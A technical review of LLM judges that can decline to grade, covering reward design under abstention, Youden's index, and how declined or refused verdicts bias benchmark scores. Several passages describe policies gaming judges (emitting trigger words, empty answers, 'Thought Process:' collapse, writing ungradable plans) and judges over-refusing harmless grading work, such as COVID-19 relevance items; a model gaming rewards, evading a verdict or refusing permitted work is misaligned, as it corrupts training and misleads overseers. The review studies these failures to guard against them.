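*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a threshold applied from outside the model to JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities without any text. According to *Narrow Decision Models*, JEV's developer trained it for calibrated decisions, using a method that isn't public. When JEV's confidence about which of two answers was better fell below the threshold, the system sent the comparison to GPT-6. On 1,610 comparisons, the two models together were 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was more elaborately written, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the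 styles matched.

Training a model to decline can also fail to carry over to a new setting. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter answering model to decline incomplete questions and say what was missing. When *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested that model and two others trained to decline, all three declined more of the questions they should have, but attempted fewer of those they could have answered. Abstain-R1 scored 44.9% overall, while the model it started from scored 49.1%. The test supplied documents with the questions, unlike Abstain-R1's training, so these scores don't measure how well the training worked in its original setting.

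### A recipe for a judge

The following recipe is inferred from these studies, none of which tested all of it on a judge. It treats missing evidence and lack of knowledge differently, because specialists can label a plan ungradable when evidence is missing, but only the judge's own errors reveal what it doesn't know.

1. Collect treatment plans that specialists have graded, from several fields of medicine. Keep at least one field, say metabolic medicine, entirely out of training.

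2. Make an ungradable twin of each plan by removing a fact that the verdict depends on, such as the kidney results. Remove an irrelevant fact from the original, so that the judge can't spot the twins by their length. Ask two specialists to confirm that the twin is ungradable and the original isn't. This gives equal numbers of both kinds, which should discourage the judge from declining everything.

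3. Train the judge to choose "pass", "fail" or "ungradable" before anything else, and to give a confidence in that choice. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a judge's set of verdicts can include "unknown", with a reward for matching the reference label. Here "ungradable" earns a reward only when it is correct. Declining everything would therefore be wrong half the time, whereas under the three-valued reward it is always safe.

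4. Start by fine-tuning on examples, since that was enough in Yin's experiment. Then, if the judge reasons before its verdict, use reinforcement learning with
$$R = 1.5y - (c-y)^2$$
where $y$ is 1 if the choice matches the reference label. With a confidence of 0.9, a right choice earns 1.49 and a wrong one −0.81. With a confidence of 0.5, they earn 1.25 and −0.25. The weight of 1.5 is arbitrary, but it follows Che and colleagues' advice to keep it above 1. Don't divide by the group's standard deviation.

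5. During training, record how often the judge calls gradable plans ungradable. If that share rises along with the reward, stop and check the balance of the data. Have specialists grade a sample of the outputs without knowing which version of the judge produced them.

6. Set a confidence threshold on new labelled plans. The judge then declines when it chooses "ungradable" or when its confidence is below the threshold, and the evaluator can change the threshold without retraining.

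7. Test the judge on the field left out of training. Compare it, at the same coverage, with the original judge and with one trained only for accuracy, giving each its own outside threshold. Unless the new judge makes fewer errors than both, use the simpler one.

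## Whether declining improves the reward signal

When a judge declines to grade an answer during training, the developer must decide what reward to give it. Depending on that choice, the policy may learn to write fewer or more ungradable answers.

In GRPO, an answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward for the group of answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

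Suppose a policy writes eight treatment plans for one patient. The judge passes two, fails four and declines to grade two. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0. The developer can either give the declined plans a score or *mask* them, which means leaving them out of both the average and the update.

| Declined plans | Group average | Advantage of a passed plan | Advantage of a failed plan | Advantage of a declined plan |
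|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 2/6 = 0.333 | +0.667 | −0.333 | none |
| Scored 0 | 2/8 = 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Scored 0.5 | 3/8 = 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | +0.125 |

(GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation changes the size of these advantages but not their signs.)

Giving ungradable plans a seemingly neutral score of 0.5 makes them more likely whenever fewer than half of the graded plans pass, even though nobody knows whether the ungradable ones are any good. The problem is therefore worst on hard prompts. If the judge fails six plans and declines to grade two, each declined plan has an advantage of +0.375 and each failed plan has an advantage of −0.125, so the policy can learn from that prompt only how to write plans the judge can't grade.

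Bottman and Oblomkov cite a proof that GRPO, given two rewards of equal size, converges on the one the policy obtains more reliably. A policy that has learned to write ungradable plans can score 0.5 every time. That is less than a pass, but more than an honest attempt earns on average when its chance of passing is below 50%.

Masking has a weaker effect. It doesn't directly make the masked plans more or less likely, while the failed plans become less likely. In an idealised model where each kind of answer grows or shrinks according to its advantage, the failed plans eventually disappear and the policy writes six good plans and two ungradable ones. The ungradable share stays the same. The risk is that the policy has some habit, such as leaving out the dose, that makes the judge decline plans it would otherwise have failed. Masking reinforces that habit because it removes the penalty those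 plans would have received.

Giving declined plans a score of 0 removes this incentive, but it also penalises good plans that the judge can't check. The policy might then avoid an unusual drug that the patient needs.

The choice between giving declined answers a fixed score and masking them matters only when the answer affects whether the judge declines. If the patient's kidney results are missing, the judge should decline all eight plans. Any fixed score then gives every plan an advantage of zero, and masking removes every plan, so the policy gets no reward signal either way. But if only two plans use a drug the judge can't check, the policy can learn to use that drug more or less often. A developer can tell these cases apart by recording whether the judge declines whole groups or only some of the answers in them.

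### Whether policies learn to avoid a verdict

Developers already mask one kind of ungradable answer, those cut off by the length limit before they reach a conclusion. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, including work on these answers. Penalising them adds noise to the reward. Masking them helps when the limit is short but not when it is long, perhaps because a short limit cuts off many good answers while a long one cuts off mostly rambling ones. If so, masking under a long limit removes a useful incentive to finish.

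In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) report that a model mostly stopped giving answers after they trained it with a reward that gave no credit for reaching a conclusion. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes/no legal questions and based the reward on the number of citations, legal terms and words. The model gave a properly formatted answer to 90.0% of 320 test questions before training and 10.9% afterwards. Its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, and the missing answers accounted for the whole drop.

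Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that never committing to an answer is the best response to such a reward. But they assume that adding "Answer: Yes" to a text doesn't affect its reward, so the same text earns the same reward with or without an answer. Not committing earns more in their proof only because they compare long texts without an answer to shorter texts with one.

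The length limit may explain much of the result. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, so many responses may have run out of space before giving an answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned reluctance to commit. They also ran the experiment only once, and the reward came from a formula, not from a judge that could decline.

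This is weak evidence that a policy will learn to evade a judge, but better evidence that a policy can stop giving answers when the reward doesn't depend on them. A developer can easily prevent the crudest form of this by having a program fail any treatment plan that doesn't name a drug and a dose, before the judge sees it. Sahoo and Shenk similarly suggest penalising missing answers and asking for the answer first.

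Policies can learn to exploit weaknesses in a judge. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues, who planted eight biases in judges. The policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. A policy could plausibly learn to make the judge decline just as quickly if doing so increased its reward as much. It might if declined answers receive a score of 0.5, but masking them gives the policy much less to gain.

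### Whether the verdicts push the policy the right way

Even if no policy tried to avoid a verdict, declining would help only if the remaining verdicts were better for training. The usual measure of this is *Youden's index*, $J$:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it passes. $J$ is TPR minus FPR, so a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.8. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, $J$ is also the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers, which here are 0.9 and 0.1. A judge that passes everything has a $J$ of 0, even if most of the answers are right.

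Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the sign of $J$ decides whether training helps. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly. In their model of GRPO, it changes at the rate

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive or zero. If $J$ is positive, the policy makes fewer mistakes over time. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is negative, training makes the policy worse. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy changed direction at $J = 0$, as predicted.

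Real judges can be far from perfect. Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers to maths problems and failed 16.2% of right ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same problems passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of right ones, for a $J$ of about 0.90.

Suppose a judge has a $J$ of 0.8 on 70% of prompts and 0 on the other 30%, where it is guessing. If right answers are equally common in both groups, its overall $J$ is

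$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.56$$

If the judge declines the prompts it would otherwise guess on, its $J$ on the rest is 0.8, but the policy learns nothing from the declined prompts.

This improvement is smaller than it looks. GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so guessing on 30% of the prompts did not reduce the judge's $J$ on the other 70%, where it was already 0.8. On average, the guesses did not move the policy in any direction, so declining to guess mainly removes noise. That noise can still be substantial, because dividing by the standard deviation makes updates from random verdicts as large as those from reliable ones. The developer could also replace the declined prompts with prompts the judge can grade, so that every group provides a useful signal.

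Declining helps more when the judge is systematically wrong. If $J$ is −0.4 on the 30%, the overall figure is still 0.44, which looks healthy, but training on the judge's grades reinforces mistakes on those prompts. This does less damage when the policy can learn the right behaviour from other prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed every reward on 40% of maths questions, making $J$ −1 on those and 1 on the rest. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Presumably what it learned from one maths problem carried over to the others. A judge that is consistently wrong about metabolic medicine would leave the policy fewer correct examples to learn from.

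A low accepted error rate doesn't guarantee a useful $J$. Suppose that 90 of 100 plans are right, and the judge passes 88 of the 100 and declines to grade the rest. If 85 of those 88 are right, the accepted error rate is only 3.4%. But the judge passed every plan it graded, right or wrong, so its $J$ on the graded plans is 0 and the policy learns nothing. A threshold chosen for a benchmark can be useless for training, so a developer should measure $J$ on the graded answers before training with that threshold.

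The theory is limited because it assumes random errors and indefinite training. Gupta and Joshi report that in the Python experiments, a policy trained with correct rewards scored 20.8. With a $J$ of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were wrongful fails and 14.6 when most were wrongful passes. The same random errors can also affect models differently. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, which gave a $J$ of 0.4, although Qwen tolerated a $J$ of 0.2.

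### Errors that a policy can repeat

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends more on whether the policy can find and repeat it than on how often it occurs at first. Random errors mostly slow learning. But if the judge wrongly passes answers that share some feature, the policy can learn to produce that feature instead of a right answer.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of wrongful passes using arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and changed it to also pass any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When the word was "python", it learned to write something resembling Python code and a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3%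 with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker. The policy didn't learn to use a word that earned a wrongful pass only half the time.

These outcomes couldn't be predicted from the checker's initial error rate, since training could collapse even when the checker passed very few wrong answers at the start. Egashira and colleagues also compared two checkers that passed near misses. One accepted errors on both sides of the right answer, and the other accepted fewer wrong answers overall but favored errors on one side. Training collapsed with the second checker but only stalled with the first.

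Declining removes the judge's low-confidence errors, but a policy may exploit the high-confidence ones. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20 of every 100 bad treatment plans. It has low confidence in 18 of those verdicts but high confidence in the other two, because those two plans cite a well-known guideline. Declining the low-confidence verdicts reduces the wrongful passes from 20 to 2. If the policy then learns to cite that guideline in every plan, the judge may pass nearly all the bad ones with high confidence.

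Gupta and Joshi's review describes real judges with similar weaknesses. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a judge passed answers that only looked like the start of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, by Li, Wu and Liu, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the judge passed empty answers. The review doesn't report the judges' confidence, so we can't rule out that a confidence threshold would have prevented some of these failures. But a program that rejects empty answers would be more reliable.

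A judge can also become less reliable as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a judge without reference answers correctly failed 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the models writing them got stronger. At 17%, the judge's $J$ can't exceed 0.17, however many right answers it passes. The test didn't involve training a policy, but it suggests a developer should keep checking the judge on the policy's latest answers, including some the judge graded confidently.

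The same research strengthens the case for scoring declined answers 0. A right answer that the judge declines becomes a wrongful fail, which does less damage than a wrongful pass. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker fail right answers that used a certain mathematical format, the policy stopped using the format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. A policy might similarly learn to choose drugs that the judge can check. But this works only if there is an alternative the judge can grade. If the judge declines every plan in metabolic medicine, a score of 0 teaches the policy nothing about that field.

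### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Some research supports simply dropping unreliable items. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reviews several training methods that filter their data and concludes that filtering has reduced *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns reward by exploiting flaws in the reward signal. Some of these methods keep only pairs of answers whose rewards differ greatly. Others filter by a reward model's uncertainty, though *RewardUQ* notes that most such studies try only one way of measuring it.

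Dropping an item also discards the grade a better judge could have given it. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead sent uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1. They trained a small model to compare two answers and to estimate how much the pair differed from the model's training data. DeepSeek-R1 compared the answers when that estimate exceeded a threshold.

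This estimate is meant to detect comparisons that the small model doesn't know how to judge, where a stronger judge can help, rather than ones people disagree on. If DeepSeek-R1 rated a pair a tie, the system set the reward difference to zero.

The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated four answers to each prompt, and the system computed each answer's advantage from its comparisons with the other three. The table gives the trained policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended prompts. The win rate before training was 24.5%.

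| Share of comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Uncertain comparisons sent | Random comparisons sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Sending uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 worked better than sending random ones at every level. But the gain over the small model alone was at most 1.7 points, while sending 6.5% of comparisons at random lowered the win rate by 1.6 points. A better judge shouldn't make the policy worse, so differences of this size may be mostly noise. The drop could also have occurred because the system treated DeepSeek-R1's preferences as nearly certain, which gave those comparisons much larger reward differences.

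The evidence that the system chose the right comparisons to pass on is stronger. On RM-Bench, a set of difficult comparisons with known answers, the small model was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 44% to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for a random 44%. DeepSeek-R1 alone was right 88.1% of the time.

The stronger judge is slow, however. On RewardBench, grading took 107 seconds without it and 540 seconds when it judged 24% of the comparisons. In medicine, the stronger judge might have to be a specialist, who can't grade thousands of plans a day.

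Xu and colleagues didn't test dropping the uncertain comparisons, so the improvement could have come partly from removing the small model's bad verdicts. In their setup, an answer that lost one comparison would still have two others, so the policy could still learn from it. Declining a comparison is therefore less drastic than declining an answer.

A stronger judge also can't fix bad criteria. Gupta and Joshi describe training a policy on medical rubrics with a weak judge. The judge credited the policy with meeting more criteria as training went on, but the share of these newly credited criteria that the policy hadn't met grew from 39% to 65%. Training with a strong judge showed no such trend, yet judges who compared the answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

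### Giving uncertain verdicts less weight

A developer without a stronger judge can keep the uncertain verdicts but give them less weight. This seems preferable to dropping them if they are poor but still better than chance. With a $J$ of 0.2, for example, the verdicts contain some useful information, and a small weight keeps part of it while limiting the noise. If $J$ is negative, a small weight slows the damage but doesn't prevent it.

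Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, tested this with a method called COSE. One model writes questions, checks that they are valid, answers them and judges its own answers. The weight of each answer in training is

$$w = \mathrm{clip}(v \cdot c_V \cdot c_J,\ 0.1,\ 1)$$

Here $v$ is the question's quality score, $c_V$ is the model's confidence in that score, and $c_J$ is its confidence in its verdict on the answer. The clip raises any weight below 0.1 to 0.1, so even the most uncertain answers have some effect. With $v = 0.78$, $c_V = 0.91$ and $c_J = 0.94$, the weight is 0.67.

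With Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy on maths was 81.4% with the weights and 68.9% without them. On general reasoning, it was 86.3% with them and 81.0% without. Wei and colleagues didn't test dropping uncertain answers.

These results are hard to believe, though. COSE supposedly raised Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, from 30% to 83% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A grading error or test questions leaking into the training data seems more likely than a real improvement of that size.

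The confidence formula is also a poor measure of a judge's uncertainty. It compares the uncertainty about each token with the maximum possible, when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. A judge with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens that is evenly split between "correct" and "incorrect" still has a confidence of 0.94 at that point. An average of 0.31, as in one of the paper's examples, would require the judge to be as uncertain at a typical token as if it were choosing at random among about 3,000 tokens. So the weights probably depend mostly on the quality of the question, and the experiment offers little evidence about weighting by the judge's confidence.

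*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) makes a more believable case for weighting. In its setup, a policy answers the same question many times, and the answer with the most votes becomes the reference label for training. A second model checks each answer by running code. Answers that pass get extra votes, and the others keep one vote each.

Training with the extra votes beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test set, and average accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2.9 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that the extra votes helped even though only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed the check were right, while removing the answers that failed the check made training worse. A checker that inaccurate would remove many right answers, so removing what it rejects is riskier than using it only to add votes.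 The extra votes affected the vote count, whereas the weights in COSE affect the size of each update.

### Paying the probability of being right

Scoring a declined answer 0.5 causes trouble because its real chance of being right is usually different. Suppose specialists would pass one in five of the plans that the judge declines. Scoring declined plans 0.2 in the eight-plan example makes the group average 0.30, so a passed plan has an advantage of +0.70, a failed one −0.30 and a declined one −0.10. Training then makes declined plans less likely, but not as strongly as failed ones.

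A developer could estimate this score by asking specialists to grade a sample of declined plans, and repeat this as the policy changes. If the policy started writing worse plans that the judge couldn't grade, fewer of the sampled plans would pass and the score would fall. This would limit the incentive to write ungradable plans without treating every declined plan as wrong.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) set the reward for each answer to the judge's estimated probability that it is right, so the judge never needs to decline. The judge doesn't see the reference answer. They corrected its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then used them to train Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems. The table gives the model's accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems.

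| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Probability from an ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Probability from their judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Their judge worked as well as the answer key in this experiment, although each result comes from a single training run and the judge is their own company's product. Its probabilities were also better calibrated on the policy's answers than the ordinary judge's (ECE 0.074 versus 0.141). But the 1.3-point difference in the policies' accuracy could easily be chance. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so better probabilities could help little there.

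The judge did worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on problems it usually got wrong. Accuracy was 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference also within the margin of error. On these problems, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. It therefore rewarded doubtful answers too generously, much as a score of 0.5 does. The reward also included partial credit for answers that went wrong late, which further narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. On average, right answers received 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41.

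Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest correcting the judge's probabilities with about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. That would help with doubtful answers, but confident errors could remain. Before correction, when their judge gave code a probability above 0.9, the code was right only 74% of the time. Declining to grade everything below 0.9 would not have removed any of those errors.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

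None of these experiments shows whether letting a judge decline produces a better policy. Testing this would require training one policy with a judge that must grade everything and another, at equal cost, with the same judge allowed to decline. No published study appears to have made this comparison. Gupta and Joshi list ten families of methods for dealing with errors in rewards, and letting a judge decline is not among them.

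The closest result comes from outside policy training. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a judge checked an AI system's steps before they were carried out, and it could defer. Its $J$ on the items it decided still fell from 0.623 to 0.177 as it had to consider longer sequences of steps. Evidently, an option to decline doesn't guarantee that the remaining verdicts will be useful.

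A proper test would need several versions of the second policy, with declined answers masked in one, scored 0 in another and sent to a stronger judge in a third, because each treatment creates different incentives. Another version should have the same number of answers masked at random, to check whether the judge declines the right ones. Every version should have the same total budget for writing and grading answers, since a judge that declines could otherwise do better only because the developer spent more on it.

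Specialists would then grade the finished policies on prompts from every field, including the fields where the judge had declined most. They should also grade some of the answers the judge declined to grade during training. If the judge declined more often as training went on, the specialists' grades on those answers would show whether the policy was attempting harder treatments or just writing vaguer plans.

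Until someone runs this test, sending declined answers to a stronger judge seems safest if one is available and affordable. Otherwise, giving them a low score, based on how often specialists pass such answers, is easier to justify than giving them 0.5. Masking is reasonable when the judge declines every answer to a prompt, because the policy then gains nothing by being vague.

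## How declined items change published scores

Evaluators often drop the items a judge declined and publish the average of the rest. Let $d$ be the share of items declined, $p_g$ the pass rate on the graded items, and $p_d$ the pass rate the declined items would have had. The published average then differs from the true pass rate by

$$p_g - \left[(1-d)\,p_g + d\,p_d\right] = d\,(p_g - p_d)$$

Leaving declined items out of a published score doesn't change it only if those items would have passed as often as the graded ones. That is unlikely when a judge declines the items it finds hard, because the model being tested probably finds many of them hard too. The published score will then be too high.

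Suppose a judge grades 80 of model A's 100 treatment plans and passes 60 of them, so the published score is 75%. If 8 of the 20 declined plans are good, the true pass rate is 68%. If none are good, it is 60%, and if all are good, it is 80%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces worst-case bounds like these to a 1989 paper by Manski and notes that the gap between the bounds equals the share of missing outcomes.

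Now suppose the judge grades 90 of model B's plans and passes 66.

| Model | Graded | Passed | Published score | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 75.0% | 60% | 80% |
| B | 90 | 66 | 73.3% | 66% | 76% |

Model A leads on the published score, but its true score could be anywhere from 14 points above Model B's to 16 points below it. If both models' declined plans would pass at the same rate, A is ahead only when that rate is above 60%. I suspect B is ahead, since plans that are hard to grade probably pass less often than that. *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to comparisons between systems that rank items for users.

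Missing verdicts can bias comparisons between models even when they are spread evenly across tasks. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well judges grade AI agents' use of software tools, got no usable score from about 3.3% of its main judge calls, even after two retries. It argues that leaving these out shouldn't bias the results, because they are spread evenly across difficulty levels and task structures. But it also links the failures to the longest outputs from GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B, so leaving them out could still bias comparisons between those models and others. The effect is probably small because so few calls failed overall.

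*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tests judges on a dental-hygiene chatbot. Missing scores clustered in particular judges and criteria, so the paper limits its conclusions to the responses every judge could score. One judge, Qwen3.8-27B, missed only 0.6% of its scores, but those gaps affected 4.4% of the responses. Running the judge again produced the same gaps.

### Judges that refuse sensitive items

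Safety refusals are the best-documented source of missing verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judges kept their verdicts when the instructions were reworded. In one task, the judges picked the more relevant of two passages for a query about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of these calls and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%. The other 23 judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, refused none.

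The company running the model marks a refusal with a code, which an evaluator's program can easily miss. In 1,000 calls, Sonnet 4.5 gave 583 verdicts, refused 249 times and gave unreadable output 168 times. A program that ignored the code would report that 41.7% of Sonnet 4.5's outputs were badly formatted. The correct rate is 22.4% of the calls it didn't refuse, which is still poor. The codes also differ between companies, so a program that recognises only one company's code will record no refusals for the rest.

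*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) compares models on a Brazilian-Portuguese benchmark with six safety items, using Claude as the judge. Claude refused to score two of the six, whatever the model had answered. The program averaged the other four, and the reports did not show that two were missing. The refusals had gone unnoticed through eight earlier reports.

On those four items, their own model averaged 9.00 out of 10 and a rival, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. Scores run from 1 to 10, so with all six items their model's average could be anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3, and the rival's from 6.8 to 9.8. Even the third-best model, which averaged 4.75, could reach 6.5. (Menezes and colleagues rest their main safety claim on a separate test with 218 items.)

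Refusals were far more common in *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a judge to rate how safely models respond to prompts in ten African languages and English. They first tried three judges, retrying each blocked judgment up to three times. The table shows the share of judgments that still failed or were blocked.

| Judge | Safe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, African languages |
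|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, a comparison of English with the African languages on unsafe prompts would have been nearly useless, because the worst-case range would have been 5 points wide for English and 36 points wide for the African languages. Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it rarely refused. A judge that grades everything could still grade badly, so they also had people check a sample of its labels. The reviewers agreed with at least 87% of those labels in each of three languages.

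Refusals also affect tests that aren't about safety. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repair broken server software, then asked four AI judges to look for signs of cheating in 3,000 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to judge 696 of them, Claude Opus 5 refused 138, GPT-6 Astra refused 11 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none. The published rates cover only the 2,272 attempts that all four judges scored. Opus 5.5 flagged 20.2% of these, but its rate across all 3,000 could be anywhere from 15% to 40%, depending on the attempts left out.

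The 728 excluded attempts may well contain more cheating than the rest, if an agent breaking into something it shouldn't also triggers refusals. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra scored nearly all of them, so anyone with the data can check whether these two evaluators flagged cheating more often in the excluded attempts than in the others.

The effect of refusals on scores depends on whether the judge is reacting to the prompt or to the answer. Claude refused to grade the same two Portuguese items for all six models, so the models were still compared on the same four remaining items. If a judge instead refuses when the answer contains something dangerous, the most harmful answers drop out of the average, and the model that wrote the most of them benefits most. An evaluator can tell which is happening by checking whether the refused items are the same for every model.

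### When a new prompt changes which items are graded

Xu's judges avoided taking sides far more often when given fuller instructions, and rewriting a prompt can similarly change which items a judge declines.

Suppose a judge declines to grade ten of a model's 100 plans and passes 63 of the other 90, for a score of 70%. The evaluator then rewrites the judge's instructions, and the judge declines ten more plans, all of which it had failed. The score rises to 63 out of 80, or 79%, although neither the model nor the set of passing plans has changed.

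The natural fix, comparing the two prompts only on plans graded under both, hides the new prompt's effect. Both give 79% on those plans, so the evaluator concludes that the prompts are interchangeable, but the comparison leaves out the ten failures that the new prompt removed. Comparing two models only on items graded for both has the same problem, so a model isn't penalized for writing plans too vague to grade.

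Bellibatlu and colleagues ran this kind of restricted comparison on the three Claude judges. Only 187 of the 250 relevance items had verdicts from all three judges under both wordings. Restricting the analysis to those items changed the estimated effect of rewording by less than 0.01 for each judge. This is reassuring about the comparison between judges, but it can't show how Sonnet 4.5 would have graded the items it refused.

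Because refusals left 130 of the 500 pairs unknown, the paper also reports worst-case bounds. Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict under both wordings in between 48.6% and 74.6% of pairs. The counts imply that it refused both wordings in 119 of the unknown pairs and only one wording in the other 11, so refusals in this experiment depended mostly on the item rather than its wording. Rewriting a whole rubric, rather than rephrasing one sentence, might have a larger effect.

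### Repairing the score

Here is the score model A would get under each of several ways of handling the declined items, using invented figures explained below.

| Method | Score for model A | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop declined plans | 75% | They would pass as often as graded plans |
| Count declined plans as failures | 60% | None of them are good |
| Give worst-case bounds | 60% to 80% | The judge's verdicts are right |
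| Have specialists grade a random sample | 68%, give or take 2 points | The verdicts are right, and specialists use the same standard |
| Correct for the judge's errors, then give bounds | 59% to 79% | The measured error rates hold for these plans |

Whichever method an evaluator chooses, it should report the number of declined items beside the score for each model and category. This requires no assumptions and almost no work. Menezes and colleagues changed their program to print the number of scored items next to every category average and the number of judge refusals for each model. *MM-JudgeBias* excludes items marked "N/A" from its scores and reports their share separately.

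The count should separate safety refusals, unreadable outputs and "can't tell" verdicts, because they need different fixes. For comparisons of two wordings, Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend three figures: the share of calls refused, the share of pairs in which the judge refused both wordings, and the share in which it refused only one. The last directly measures whether the wording affects what gets graded.

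Counting missing verdicts as failures makes sense when the model being tested is responsible for them. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) does this when a model reviewing medical records returns no readable verdict, and Fu and colleagues fail an agent that still refuses a task after three retries. When the judge declines, the same rule penalises the model for the judge's limitations. It also makes the lower bound the official score, which favours models whose answers are easy to grade.

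Grading a random sample of the declined items is the most useful remedy if specialists are available. Suppose the benchmark has 10,000 plans in the same proportions as before, so the judge has declined 2,000 of model A's. Specialists grade 100 of these, chosen at random, and pass 40. The estimate for A is then

$$0.8 \times 75\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 68\%$$

With only 100 plans graded, the 40% pass rate is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Declined plans are a fifth of the total, so the overall score is uncertain by only about 2 points either way. The 100 human grades have narrowed the score's range from 20 points to about 4. If specialists also pass 40 of 100 declined plans from model B, its score is 70%, give or take 1 point. B is now ahead by 2 points, which is still just within the combined margin of error.

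The sample has to be random, since specialists who choose their own plans may avoid the awkward ones. It also won't settle much if the judge declined because the rubric allows several grades, as the specialists will then disagree with each other. (Forcing the judge to grade the declined plans is a test of the judge, not a substitute for the specialists.)

Passing declined items to another judge is cheaper, but the second judge may be stricter or more lenient. On the attempts that all four judges scored in *Incident-Arena*, GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3% as suspicious or worse, compared with 20.2% for Opus 5.5. Using Astra's verdicts where Opus 5.5 declined would therefore raise the apparent rate of cheating even if those attempts were no more suspicious than the rest. An evaluator should first compare the two judges on items both have graded.

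### Correcting for the judge's errors

The bounds so far take every verdict at face value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct a score when the judge's error rates are known. Let $\theta$ be the share of graded plans that are bad, $t$ the share of bad plans that the judge fails, and $f$ the share of good plans that it wrongly fails. The judge then fails a share $s$ of all graded plans, where

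$$s = t\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \quad \text{so} \quad \theta = \frac{s-f}{t-f}$$

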